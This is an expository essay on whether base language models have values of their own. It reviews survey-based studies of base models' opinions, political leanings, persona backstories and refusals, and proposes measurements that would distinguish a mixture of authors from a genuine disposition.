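Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, put this into practice with a small network trained on sequences of ones and zeros. Each sequence had its own fixed chance of a one, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They had the network generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and recorded the share of ones in each. The shares were spread evenly, as the chances had been in training. When they instead prompted the network with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares clustered at low values, close to what Bayes' rule gives for that evidence.

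We could apply the same procedure to our example by having a base model answer a hundred such questions in each of many documents. On the mixture reading, about 70% of the documents would have around 90 yes answers and the rest around 10. On the average reading, nearly all of them would have between 55 and 77. However, moral questions aren't as interchangeable as ones and zeros, and Aswadi and colleagues used only small networks and artificial data, so this is only a proposal for base models.

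Another, simpler check is whether the model's predictions stay the same on average after it reads its own samples. In the example, the model answers yes 66% of the time and then has an 86% chance of another yes, and it answers no 34% of the time and then has a 26% chance of a yes. These chances average out to the original 66%. A mixture over fixed authors always has this property, because a model's own samples give it no new information about the world. Falck and colleagues tested for it in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data. It held for short sequences, but the predictions drifted on longer ones. So at least some real models aren't exact mixtures over fixed sources, and a base model might drift towards one moral outlook as it writes, though these experiments didn't involve moral questions.

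### A disposition as a shift in log-odds

On the disposition reading, the network leans the same way whoever the author is. We can model this lean using the odds of a yes, which are its probability divided by the probability of a no. A's odds are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9. A disposition multiplies both by the same number, which is the same as adding a constant to their logarithms. Adding a fixed number of percentage points wouldn't work, because an author who already says yes 95% of the time has only five points left to gain.

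Suppose the network doubles the odds of a yes. A's odds become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%, and B's become 2 to 9, about 18%. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by 0.69 in each case. The starting points are the rates at which A and B say yes in the training text, since a lean can only be measured against a baseline.

| Probability of | Average | Mixture | Mixture with doubled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
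| Yes to one question | 66% | 66% | 72% |
| Yes to both questions | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Another yes after a yes | 66% | 86% | 89% |
| The same answer twice | 55% | 82% | 84% |

Doubling the odds of a yes in both A and B raises its probability in a default completion from 66% to 72%, which multiplies the overall odds by about 1.3 instead of 2. A gains less than five percentage points because its probability was already high, and B gains eight points but has less than a third of the weight. A researcher who looked only at bare prompts would therefore underestimate the lean.

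Such a lean would hardly show in perplexity either. janus is right that any departure from the training text raises the pretraining loss, but this one raises it by only about 0.02 on the token that gives the verdict. If a Reddit comment has 50 tokens and only one gives a verdict, the model's perplexity would rise from 13 to about 13.005. The good scores that Kang and colleagues report are therefore compatible with quite a strong lean on moral questions. Training pushes against the lean only weakly, and a network with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by learning other things.

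Experiments with small networks also show that a network trained on prediction can depart systematically from its training text. Aswadi and colleagues review studies in which each training sequence comes from one of a fixed set of hidden sources, such as urns with different mixes of colored balls. The best predictor would learn exactly which urns exist. When there are many urns, though, the trained networks behave as if any urn were possible, which makes their predictions worse. Aswadi and colleagues found the same pattern with their own method. A network can therefore weight possibilities differently from its training text, although this difference isn't a value.

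### Skewed text and favored authors

By this definition, the model that says yes 66% of the time has no disposition, but it isn't neutral. If half of the public would say yes, the model is 16 points more permissive than the public because it copies its training text accurately. Kang and colleagues point out that base models reflect the demographics and discussion habits of text on the web, and they leave open which groups are over- or underrepresented. A gap between a base model and a survey could therefore come from the training text, the network or both. Separating the two requires counting how writers in the training text answer the question. Developers often keep that text private, but Minder and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3 and released their data and models, so researchers could do the count there.

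A preference for certain authors is harder to classify. If the network imitates A and B perfectly but gives A a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.7, it will say yes to a single question about 72% of the time, the same as with doubled odds. It will say yes to both questions 63% of the time, compared with 64% for doubled odds, and nobody knows the real weights accurately enough to use that difference.

On the mixture reading, this model can still be described as a mixture with unusual weights. On the disposition reading, the network prefers A's outlook whenever the prompt leaves it a choice, and that preference is a fixed feature of its parameters. Both readings predict the same text, so no experiment can settle which is right.

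If the preference is strong enough, the second description becomes more natural. Kang and colleagues describe post-trained models as having a personality largely independent of context. In the formula, that means one author has nearly all the weight whatever the prompt contains, and most people would willingly call that author's values the model's own. Kang and colleagues offer this as an account of what post-training does, and did not measure it directly.

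The mixture formula can fit even doubled odds exactly if we replace A with an author who says yes 95% of the time and B with one who says yes 18% of the time. Falck and colleagues draw on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which implies that such a fit is nearly always possible. If a model's probabilities for a sequence of answers don't depend on their order, some mixture of hidden sources reproduces them. The average reading is also a mixture, with a single author who says yes 66% of the time. So we can test the claim that the model is a mixture only if the authors in the formula are writers, or kinds of writer, in the training text.

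With the authors fixed in this way, a preference for A and a lean within every author predict different results, because evidence about the author overrides the preference but leaves the lean in place. If the prompt opens with a passage that B is a hundred times more likely than A to have written, a model with the training text's weights will say yes about 12% of the time. A model that gives A extra weight will say yes about 13% of the time, and one that doubles every author's odds of saying yes will do so about 20% of the time.

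### Measurements that would separate the readings

The calculations suggest several things to measure.

1. Agreement within a document. The researcher asks a base model several related questions in one document and compares the answers with answers to the same questions in separate documents. Agreement well above chance counts against the average reading. Half of the questions should have reversed wording, so that an author with a consistent view has to say yes to some and no to others, because a model that merely repeats its last answer would otherwise look like a model with an author. Kang and colleagues report that base models can lose track of a speaker's intentions over long conversations, so the questions should also be close together.

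2. The spread across long documents. Following Aswadi and colleagues, the researcher has the model write many documents from the same bare prompt and records the share of yeses in each. Separate clusters suggest distinct authors, and a single narrow cluster suggests an average. A single cluster could also come from one dominant persona, so this needs to go together with the next measurement.

3. The gap between the model and known authors. The prompt contains enough writing by a real person to identify them, or a long first-person backstory, and the researcher compares the model's answers with that person's own. A gap of similar size and direction in log-odds across very different people is the best evidence for a disposition. If the gaps are large but point in different directions, the model is just a poor mimic.

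4. The effect of more evidence about the author. Here the researcher lengthens the identifying passage step by step. A lean that shrinks towards nothing comes from the weights on authors, and one that levels off above zero comes from how the model writes all of them.

5. Drift. The researcher compares the model's average answer early in a document it writes itself with its average answer later on, across many documents. A mixture over fixed authors has none. Real conversations do drift, since arguments get heated and people give in, so the comparison has to be with human documents of the same length.

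6. A change in the training text. If developers pretrain the same network on text with more B-type authors, its answers should move by the amount the formula gives. A lean that stays the same size in log-odds after the change would point to the network or the training method. Minder and colleagues altered about a tenth of the documents in this kind of controlled comparison, but they measured values only after post-training. A lean could also pass to models built on the base model, such as the reward models that developers use to score answers.

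7. The network's internal state. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions that correspond to character traits from a network's activations at different points in pretraining, and uses them to make later versions of the model express the trait more strongly. A researcher could record how far the activations lie along such a direction while a base model writes as many different authors. On the mixture reading, the position should follow the author. A constant offset in the direction of kindness, say, would fit a disposition, but only if changing it also changed the answers.

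## Questionnaires given to base models

Pollsters have thousands of well-tested questions about values, and records of how people answered them. Since 2023, several research groups have put such questions to base models and compared the answers with people's. The results depend heavily on how the prompt presents the possible answers, so they don't easily show whether a base model favors some values over others.

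### Turning a survey question into a prompt

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the method that most later studies copied. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics from abortion to automation. They laid out each one like an exam question, with lettered options and "Answer:" at the end, and read the probability the model gave to each letter.

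Suppose the question is how often it is acceptable to lie to a dying person, with four options from "Always" (A) to "Never" (D). In this invented example, the model gives A a probability of 0.12, B 0.06, and C and D 0.01 each. The other 0.80 goes to tokens that aren't answers, such as a line break. The researcher ignores those and rescales the four answer probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%. The method treats these percentages as the model's distribution of opinion, even though they are based on only a fifth of the total probability.

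Santurkar and colleagues then compared them with the public's answers, say 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many options over it moves. Here the distance is 0.45. The largest possible distance with four options is 3, so they would divide 0.45 by 3 and subtract the result from 1, for a score of 0.85. A perfect match scores 1. The advantage of this measure is that confusing "Always" with "Often" lowers the score less than confusing "Always" with "Never".

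### Whose opinions base models seemed to match

The study covered nine models, four of them base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The study warned that j1-grande might have had some post-training, since its developer hadn't described it fully. All four matched political moderates best. For example, ada scored 0.822 with moderates, 0.811 with people who call themselves very conservative, and 0.791 with those who call themselves very liberal. The base models were also closest to people on lower incomes, and to Protestants and Catholics.

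Post-training seemed to change this. text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative. It matched every political group less closely than ada did, because it tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

Santurkar and colleagues said in a footnote that they don't view language models as having opinions of their own, and that "LM opinions" was shorthand for the opinions of the people involved in making them. Their results could suggest that base models start out as moderates and that post-training makes them liberal, but they didn't draw that conclusion. They also noted that their questions were in English and about the United States. To check that layout wasn't driving the results, they repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and option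 orders, and reported that their findings held up.

### The preference for the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested the questionnaire method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The base models included GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia and the Llama series.

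Most of the questions were about plain facts, such as a person's sex, health insurance and income. They reveal little about values, but they are a good test of the method because the census had 3.2 million people's answers to compare with. Answers were spread more evenly on some questions than on others. Americans divide almost equally between male and female, but nearly all of them answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

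The researchers measured this spread with entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. Each base model had similar entropy on every question, whereas a model predicting the population's answers should have high entropy on the question about sex and low entropy on the one about giving birth. Entropy differed far more between models than between questions, and larger models had higher entropy.

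Much of this came from a tendency to choose the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put each question to the models with the options in different orders, so that "male" was sometimes A and sometimes B. A model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often over all the orders. All the models departed substantially from this, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to choose the same letter every time. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with too many men under the usual order of options, and one with too many women when the order was reversed.

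When the researchers shuffled the letters separately from the positions, the models still preferred A wherever it appeared, so this effect differs from people's tendency to favor options near the top of a questionnaire's list. The researchers suspected that the models preferred A because many English sentences begin with the word "A". To test this, they relabelled option B as "I", which begins even more sentences, and the small models switched to preferring "I". When they used letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions grew.

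To remove these effects, the researchers asked the models each question with its options in every possible order, or in up to 5,000 orders if there were more than six options, and averaged the answers. The entropy of the base models' answers was then close to 1 for every question at every model size, meaning that the answers were spread roughly evenly across the options, even for the questions about sex and giving birth. They were closer to an even spread than to the answers of the US population or of any state's population. The same happened with Pew's opinion questions and the World Values Survey, and with other prompt wordings.

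### How even answers can look like moderate opinions

These results suggest another explanation for the match with moderates, which is that a model can score close to them just by spreading its answers evenly. In a hypothetical survey question with four options, moderates split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, conservatives split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and liberals are the mirror image of conservatives. A program with no opinions that ignores the question and gives each option 25% would score 0.97 with moderates and 0.75 with each of the other groups on the scale Santurkar and colleagues used.

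Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained much of the earlier pattern. In the Pew polls, moderates gave the most evenly spread answers of the ideological groups, people on low incomes gave the most even of the income groups, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most even of the religious groups. The groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found the models represented badly, such as widowed people and those over 65, gave the least even answers in their categories. Changing the order of the options couldn't have exposed the problem, because a program that gives every option the same probability gets the same score in any order.

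Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues criticized only surveys given to models as multiple-choice prompts, and called for better methods. The base models may still have contained information about public opinion.

Models also filled in entire questionnaires, with a summary of their previous answers in each new prompt. A simple classifier could tell these questionnaires from real census records more than 90% of the time. The mixture reading predicts that a model will keep to one person's answers, so that each questionnaire describes a plausible person. The classifier's success is weak evidence against this, because it could have succeeded just by noticing that too many people had recently given birth.

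### Political tests

Another approach is to give a model a political quiz and plot the result. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 such quizzes, ten times each, to 24 post-trained models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. Most of the post-trained models scored left of center on most of the quizzes, but the base models did not.

Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, Rozado had the models write their answers. Each prompt contained one question, the allowed answers, and a request to choose one. A second model, GPT-3.5, then decided which allowed answer the text matched, if any. Rozado's own judgments agreed with GPT-3.5's 93% of the time for the post-trained models, but only 56% of the time for the base models.

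On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the post-trained models. Some invalid responses were incoherent, and others digressed without choosing an answer. The base models' invalid rate rose to 60% in a variant that omitted the final request to choose, lowered the temperature and allowed longer responses.

When a response was invalid, Rozado's program tried again, up to ten times. If every question had a 42% failure rate, only about one in 6,000 would still lack an answer after ten attempts, so the finished quizzes would look almost complete even though nearly half of the model's responses had been invalid. Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive for this reason. In a blog post with the same title, Rozado also plotted the score that random answers would produce, for comparison with the models' scores.

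The comparison matters because political quizzes usually add up points for left-wing and right-wing answers, so random answers roughly cancel out. When a model does lean one way, noise pulls its score toward the center. Suppose 70% of a model's meaningful answers are left-wing, but half of its recorded answers are effectively random. Then 60% of its recorded answers will be left-wing, and on a scale where 0 is the center and 1 is as far left as possible, its score will fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

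*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used three of the same quizzes, and its base models again scored close to the center. Three other methods in the study, which didn't use quizzes, found a very mild left-wing lean in the base models. The study suggests that incoherent answers may have made the quiz results too noisy to show the lean. A network that accurately copied slightly left-wing training text would also show this lean.

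### Numbered options in newer models

Newer base models are much better at many tasks, but a recent experiment suggests that they still have trouble with questionnaires. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how opinions in post-training data affect a model's answers. They first asked three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, Pew questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They numbered the options and recorded the number with the highest score.

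Before any post-training, all three models chose option 1 at least 94.9% of the time in each set of questions. Across 460 answers each, Llama and OLMo chose something else only once.

Liu and colleagues left the base models out of their analysis of values. They argued that these models hadn't been trained to answer in the required format, so their outputs couldn't be interpreted as preferences. They could have calculated a political score from the base models' answers. Among the questions on which a model agrees with one of the two groups, their main measure is the share on which it agrees with the first. If option 1 was the Democrats' usual answer to 45 questions and the Republicans' usual answer to 30, a model that always picked option 1 would score 0.6, which would look like a mild preference for Democrats.

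Taking only the highest-scoring option hides how strongly the model preferred option 1. A model that gave it 26% and the other three options slightly less would choose it every time, just like one that gave it 99%. Liu and colleagues also kept the options in a fixed order. Their result shows that the format failed but leaves open whether the content of the options had a weaker influence.

### Letting the model answer freely

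One solution to the trouble caused by the letters and numbers is to leave them out. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models, Qwen3-14B Base and two sizes of Olmo 3, with post-trained versions of the same models. They chose 59 questions about economics from a Pew survey. For the base models, they wrote each question as a line in an interview, followed by the label "PARTICIPANT:", and had each model write 100 replies per question. Another model then matched each reply to one of Pew's four options.

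The base models didn't see the options, so they couldn't favor one because of its place in a list. About 80% to 87% of their replies were usable, depending on the model. The judge agreed with a human expert on how to match replies to options in 74% of a sample of 200, or 81% if we count only the replies that both matched to an option.

The researchers also asked the questions of particular groups by beginning the interview with an extra exchange in which the participant described themselves, for example as a Democrat. There were seven conditions, including one without a description.

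Base models matched the human answers better than their post-trained versions did in every condition. Their average Wasserstein distance from the human answers (not divided by 3; lower is better) was 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained models and 0.58 for an even spread of answers. The post-trained models wrote very similar replies each time, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

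The post-trained models were usually better when the researchers asked directly what percentage of Americans would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this task estimation, and call writing individual replies emulation. A model may therefore hold information about public opinion that doesn't show up when it writes as one person.

The base models' advantage over an even spread was much smaller when measured by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to a different option for two distributions to match, however far it moves. The base models scored between 0.25 and 0.27, and an even spread scored 0.27. They beat the even spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons, compared with 20 of 21 on the Wasserstein measure. So they usually put their probability near the right options but often got the exact percentages wrong.

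Grief-Albert and colleagues also tried the older method of reading the probabilities of the answer letters, using Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The base models still did better than the post-trained ones, but the largest base model's answers were little better than an even spread across the options. They suspected a bias toward certain answer positions, which is partly why they used open replies for their main results.

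A program with no opinions can also easily seem to have a political side. By their figures, an even spread across the options on these 59 questions is a distance of 0.50 from Republicans' answers and 0.71 from Democrats'. A program that chose options at random would therefore look more like a Republican, only because Democrats' answers were less evenly spread.

### Whether even answers show neutrality

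The census experiment gives good reason to doubt that base models give balanced answers because they represent both sides of an issue and favor neither. Neutrality wouldn't explain an even split on whether a person has given birth in the past year. Text on the web contains plenty of evidence that most people haven't, and a model using that evidence would mostly answer no. If a model answers both this question and a question about abortion evenly, the most likely explanation is that the format isn't drawing on what the network has learned. Any survey of a base model's values should therefore include factual questions with lopsided answers as a control.

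The format may explain part of the failure. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that we can't assume a base model is trying to answer a question correctly. They are writing about reasoning tests, but the argument applies to surveys too. A textbook might follow "Answer:" with a wrong option and then explain the mistake, so a base model could reasonably do the same. They found worked examples of wrong reasoning in the pretraining data of an OLMo model.

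A question with lettered options followed by "Answer:" also suggests an exam or an answer key, written by someone who sets exams. A well-made answer key uses each letter about equally often. If nothing in the question shows which option is correct, as often happens with questions of opinion, the model can sensibly give each letter a similar probability. Those probabilities are weak evidence of what the same network would write in a sermon or a forum thread, where people do give their opinions. The next group of experiments tests this directly by changing the document around the question.

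Averaging over different answer orders can also hide a real leaning. Suppose the content of a question makes a model twice as likely to say yes as no, but the model is also fifty times as likely to choose A as B. If yes is A, the odds of a yes are 100 to 1, or about 99%. If yes is B, they are 2 to 50, or about 4%. The average is 51%, which looks balanced, but without the preference for A the model would say yes 67% of the time. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities would recover the 2 to 1 exactly if the two effects multiply in this way, but nobody knows whether they do in real models.

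Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the probabilities, so their even results are weak evidence that the content of the options made little difference to the smaller models in this format, because those models had the strongest preference for A. The results are better evidence of this for the larger models, whose preference for A was weaker.

A centrist score on a political quiz is ambiguous. A model with moderate views would get one, but so would a model that answered at random, or one that wrote as a committed left-winger half the time and a committed right-winger the other half. The last case is possible because Rozado put each question in a separate prompt, so a different implied author could answer each time. Asking all the questions in one document, some of them twice in different words, would help distinguish these cases.

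### Whether matching a population shows values

The open interviews avoid many of these problems and are good evidence that base models can reproduce some of the variety in human opinion. But the better a base model matches a population, the less we can learn from its answers about any values of its own. Both the average reading and the mixture reading predict a match when the training text reflects the population.

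A match doesn't rule out a disposition either. Suppose again that 66% of the writers in the training text would say yes to a question but only half of the public would. If the network leaned towards no strongly enough to bring its share of yes answers down to about 50%, it would appear to match the public almost perfectly, because its lean would cancel out the skew in the text. A poor match is also hard to interpret, because the Pew answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues used date from 2019, whereas their models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, and public opinion may have changed in between.

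When the participant in the interview described their politics in one sentence, the base models' answers tended to differ more between groups that disagree more in reality. The correlations between the models' differences and the human ones were 0.61 to 0.75. This is evidence against a strict average reading, on which the model wouldn't adjust to the implied author at all.

However, the differences between groups were only about 70% as large as the real ones. The network may pull different authors towards a common outlook, but there are simpler explanations. "I am a Democrat" leaves a lot of uncertainty about the speaker, and the judge's mistakes would also make the groups look more alike. If the judge assigned a fifth of the replies to random options, that alone would shrink the differences by a fifth. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size, which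 fits with an assistant playing stereotypes.

Neither kind of distance in the study shows the direction of a model's errors. A model whose simulated Democrats worried too much about inequality would get the same score as one whose simulated Democrats worried too little. To look for a disposition, a researcher would need to know whether the errors ran in the same direction for every group. Grief-Albert and colleagues' method provides the data to check this, since it records how often each group's simulated members chose each option. Even if the errors did run in the same direction, the cause could be the interview format, because people who agree to talk to an interviewer may differ from the rest of their group.

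## Experiments that change the document around the question

To find out whether an answer comes from a base model or from the document it is continuing, a researcher can keep the question and change the rest of the document, such as the speaker, the layout or the preceding paragraph. The answers nearly always change too. To conclude from this that the model has no values, as people often do, a researcher would also have to show that nothing stays fixed while the answers change, which is much harder.

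Suppose that two thirds of real forum replies and a fifth of real sermons excuse lying to a dying person. A base model excuses the lie in 80% of the forum replies it writes and 33% of its sermons. Those rates differ by 47 points, but in both settings the model's odds of excusing the lie are twice those of the human writers. A researcher who saw only the model's figures would conclude that it has no stable view. Detecting its lean toward excusing the lie requires human figures for every setting, which most of these experiments don't have.

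### Unrelated text around a questionnaire

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023). Their main subject was a version of ChatGPT, a post-trained model. They gave it a psychological questionnaire that scores ten personal values, including benevolence, tradition and power, and surrounded the questions with unrelated material. This was either the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on a kind of music, such as jazz or gospel, or a short conversation about chess or grammar. In a third version, they wrote the question as C++ code, Python code or a settings file. They asked every question in a separate prompt and repeated the questionnaire with the answer options in 50 random orders.

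The topic of conversation and the text format each changed all ten scores by a statistically significant amount, and the music paragraphs changed nine of them. Kovač and colleagues measured the changes with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores around them. The largest change was 5.86, in the score for power, between an ordinary chat and C++ code. The largest they found in studies of people was 0.53, for example for the change in how much people valued conformity from age 20 to 28.

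That comparison exaggerates the difference between ChatGPT and people. In the human studies, the spread comes from differences between people, while for ChatGPT it comes from shuffling the order of the answers to the same questionnaire. Shuffling may change the scores much less, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger d. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between people and answer orders isn't perfect.

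They also checked whether the model kept the same priorities by correlating its ten scores in one setting with its ten scores in another. The correlation between the chat and the C++ code was 0.05, so the model's priorities in the two were almost unrelated. The correlation was 0.86 between the chat and the settings file. It was at least 0.77 between any two of the music paragraphs, so those paragraphs changed the scores but left the order of the model's priorities largely intact. For comparison, the average for people followed from age 20 to 28 was 0.59.

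Kovač and colleagues conclude that we should think of a language model as a superposition of perspectives rather than as an individual. A perspective can be that of a person, a log file or a computer program. This view fits the C++ result well, since a questionnaire inside a program has no obvious respondent, but the music result less well. Post-training may explain what stayed fixed there, because it gives a model one dominant character, the Assistant, who could have answered after every paragraph.

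The study contains a little evidence about base models. Kovač and colleagues told 16 models to answer as a person who cares strongly about certain values, and measured how far those values rose above the others on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of ChatGPT scored 0.68, and a post-trained version of Meta's LLaMA scored 0.52. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, apparently the only base model in the comparison, scored at most 0.09 on the same questionnaire.

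This result is not good evidence that a base model holds firmly to its own values. The questions had lettered options, and the researchers took the model's most probable letter. In this format, base models often choose the same letter whatever the question. Kovač and colleagues warn that a model can look stable because it fails at the task. An unchanged answer counts as a sign of a disposition only once researchers have shown that the model changes its answer when the document implies an author who would clearly answer differently.

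### Life stories from a near-empty prompt

Base models do respond to a described speaker when the description is natural writing. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) prompted the OpenAI base model davinci-002 with little more than "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 answers. In one, the narrator is in their sixties, grew up poor in the backwoods, and remembers a mother who couldn't resist roses at 29 cents a stem when the family needed bread and milk.

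These stories are some of the best available examples of what a base model writes when the prompt specifies almost nothing. The model wrote about particular people with particular childhoods and money troubles, as the mixture reading predicts. But even this prompt wasn't neutral, because it implies someone willing to talk about themselves. Moon and colleagues also kept the wording simple because academic language tended to produce more educated narrators.

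The researchers then used the stories to simulate an opinion poll. Few of the stories mention everything a pollster would record. GPT-4o extracted any age, income or education that a story stated. When a story left out one of these details, a Llama 3 model continued it with an answer to a demographic question, 40 times per question, to give the narrator a range of probable traits. Moon and colleagues matched each respondent in a Pew survey with the most similar narrator and added the respondent's own demographic details to the story. Finally, the base versions of Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B answered six to eight survey questions in a row as that narrator.

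For comparison, they also gave the models the same demographic details as a list of questions and answers, or as a short biography written from a template. On a survey about food and medicine, Llama's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.227 with the life stories, 0.238 with the list and 0.254 with the biography. Two random halves of the human respondents differed by only 0.057. With Mixtral, the template biography came closer to the human answers than the life stories did on two of the three surveys. Life stories therefore had a small and inconsistent advantage over the demographic details alone.

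Moon and colleagues report improvements of up to 18%, but that figure matches a different comparison. They attached some respondents' details to randomly chosen life stories, so that a retired man's details might follow a student's story. Llama's distance rose to 0.270. This suggests that the model used the story as well as the details, but the contradictions could also have made its answers worse in general.

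The study also measured whether the narrators' answers to different questions were correlated, as people's are. Cronbach's alpha, which is usually between 0 and 1, is higher when people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others. On the food and medicine survey, it was 0.78 for people and 0.71 for Llama with the life stories. If the average reading were right, the answers would be independent and alpha would be near 0. However, the smaller Llama-3-8B reached values as high as 0.78 while matching the human answers much less well, which Moon and colleagues attribute to its tendency to repeat its previous choice. The same tendency could have raised the larger model's alpha, which weakens this evidence for the mixture reading.

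Llama matched people aged 18 to 49 best and people over 65 worst, whether it was given a life story, a list or a biography. With the life stories, the distances were 0.200 and 0.303. Moon and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models lean towards the young. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that people over 65 gave the least evenly spread answers of any age group, so any model with noisy answers would match them worst. We can't tell from the distances alone whether the model gave its older narrators the views of younger people or just answered more randomly.

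### Longer interviews and partisan hostility

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single request with an interview. Base models answered ten open-ended questions about their life, neighborhood, health and political views, with all their earlier answers in the prompt. The interviews averaged about 2,500 tokens.

Without checks, the base models often lost track of who was speaking. A narrator born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state, and some answers turned into computer code or a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. Kang and colleagues used a post-trained model to check every answer and reject those that contradicted the story or no longer read as part of the interview. They collected around 40,000 interviews this way and had five base models continue them with answers to political surveys.

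One survey asked Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties on qualities such as morality and intelligence. The researchers calculated a hostility gap, meaning how much more favorably a party's own members rate it than their opponents do. For the Democratic Party, the gap was 1.63 among people. With Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, it was 0.05 when the prompt described the speaker in a list of questions and answers, and 1.02 when the prompt used a long interview.

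The study also comes close to isolating the effect of document type. Besides the list, it used a first-person biography ("I am a Republican") and a second-person one ("You are a Republican"), both built from the same kinds of demographic facts. Mistral-Small's gap was 0.18 with the first and 0.44 with the second, so the layout made a large difference even though the information was much the same. Mixtral-8x22B went the other way, from 0.69 with the list to 0.55 with either biography. Mistral-Small showed the least hostility towards Democrats of the five models with the list, and the most with Moon and colleagues' shorter life stories. If some models were inclined to write more hostile partisans than others, we would expect their ranking to change less.

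Another survey is a better test of whether the models have leanings of their own. It asked people to guess how members of the other party would rate the two parties, then compared the guesses with the real ratings. People expect more extreme ratings than their opponents give. The average error for Republicans in the human study was 1.18, and the corresponding figures for the five base models follow.

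| Base model | List of traits | Long interview |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 2.92 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.77 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.50 | 1.06 |

With only a list of traits, the error was positive for some networks and negative for others. With the long interviews, four of the five networks came within 0.2 of the human figure. The corresponding figures for Democrats ran from −1.42 to 2.71 with the list and from 0.23 to 1.09 with the interviews. If the differences between networks had come from fixed leanings, they should have persisted when the author was described better. Most shrank, which suggests that they came from how each network filled in a vaguely described author, or from how well it handled the list format. Qwen2 is an exception, and its remaining error might be a real leaning.

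The interviews differ from the list in both layout and content, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Kang and colleagues also tried Mistral-Small with interviews ranging from about 600 to 2,100 words, and the longer ones matched people better. Rejecting the inconsistent answers reduced the distance from the human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. The mixture formula predicts this reduction, since a story that contradicts itself spreads the weight over several authors.

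All five base models gave a smaller hostility gap than people did with every kind of description. The models may lean towards mildness, but randomness in their answers would also shrink any difference between two groups. When given only the list, though, three of the five overstated the error in the table, so those three weren't mild about everything.

The other fixed pattern is that the models matched Republicans less well than Democrats in most settings. Kang and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that language models reflect liberal attitudes more accurately. But the distances don't show the direction of the errors, so the cause could be a common lean to the left or just noise.

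Researchers still use this method. *Anamnesis* (2026), an open-source platform for simulated surveys, uses life stories sampled from base models. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses the same interview questions to create Democratic and Republican participants.

### Refusals in a chat layout

A chat layout also implies an author. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful requests, each formatted as a user's message with the assistant's reply to come next. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of a set of harmless ones. Their post-trained versions refused 90% and 3%.

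The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They always took the most probable next token, so the 48% doesn't measure how likely the model was to refuse any one request. They warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output, and advise against relying on the exact rate.

Some of these refusals may come from confusion, since a model that misunderstood the request might also begin with "I'm sorry". But confusion would cause refusals of harmless requests too. If 3% is the average for the three models, none refused more than 9% of the harmless requests, so the models did respond to the harm in some way.

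That doesn't make refusal a value of the network. The prompt contains a request for something dangerous, followed by a label marking the next speaker as an assistant. In stories, interviews and customer service logs, most people in that position would refuse, so a good predictor should write a refusal. The researchers used the label "assistant" for Gemma partly because the base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with Gemma's usual chat template, which calls the speaker "model".

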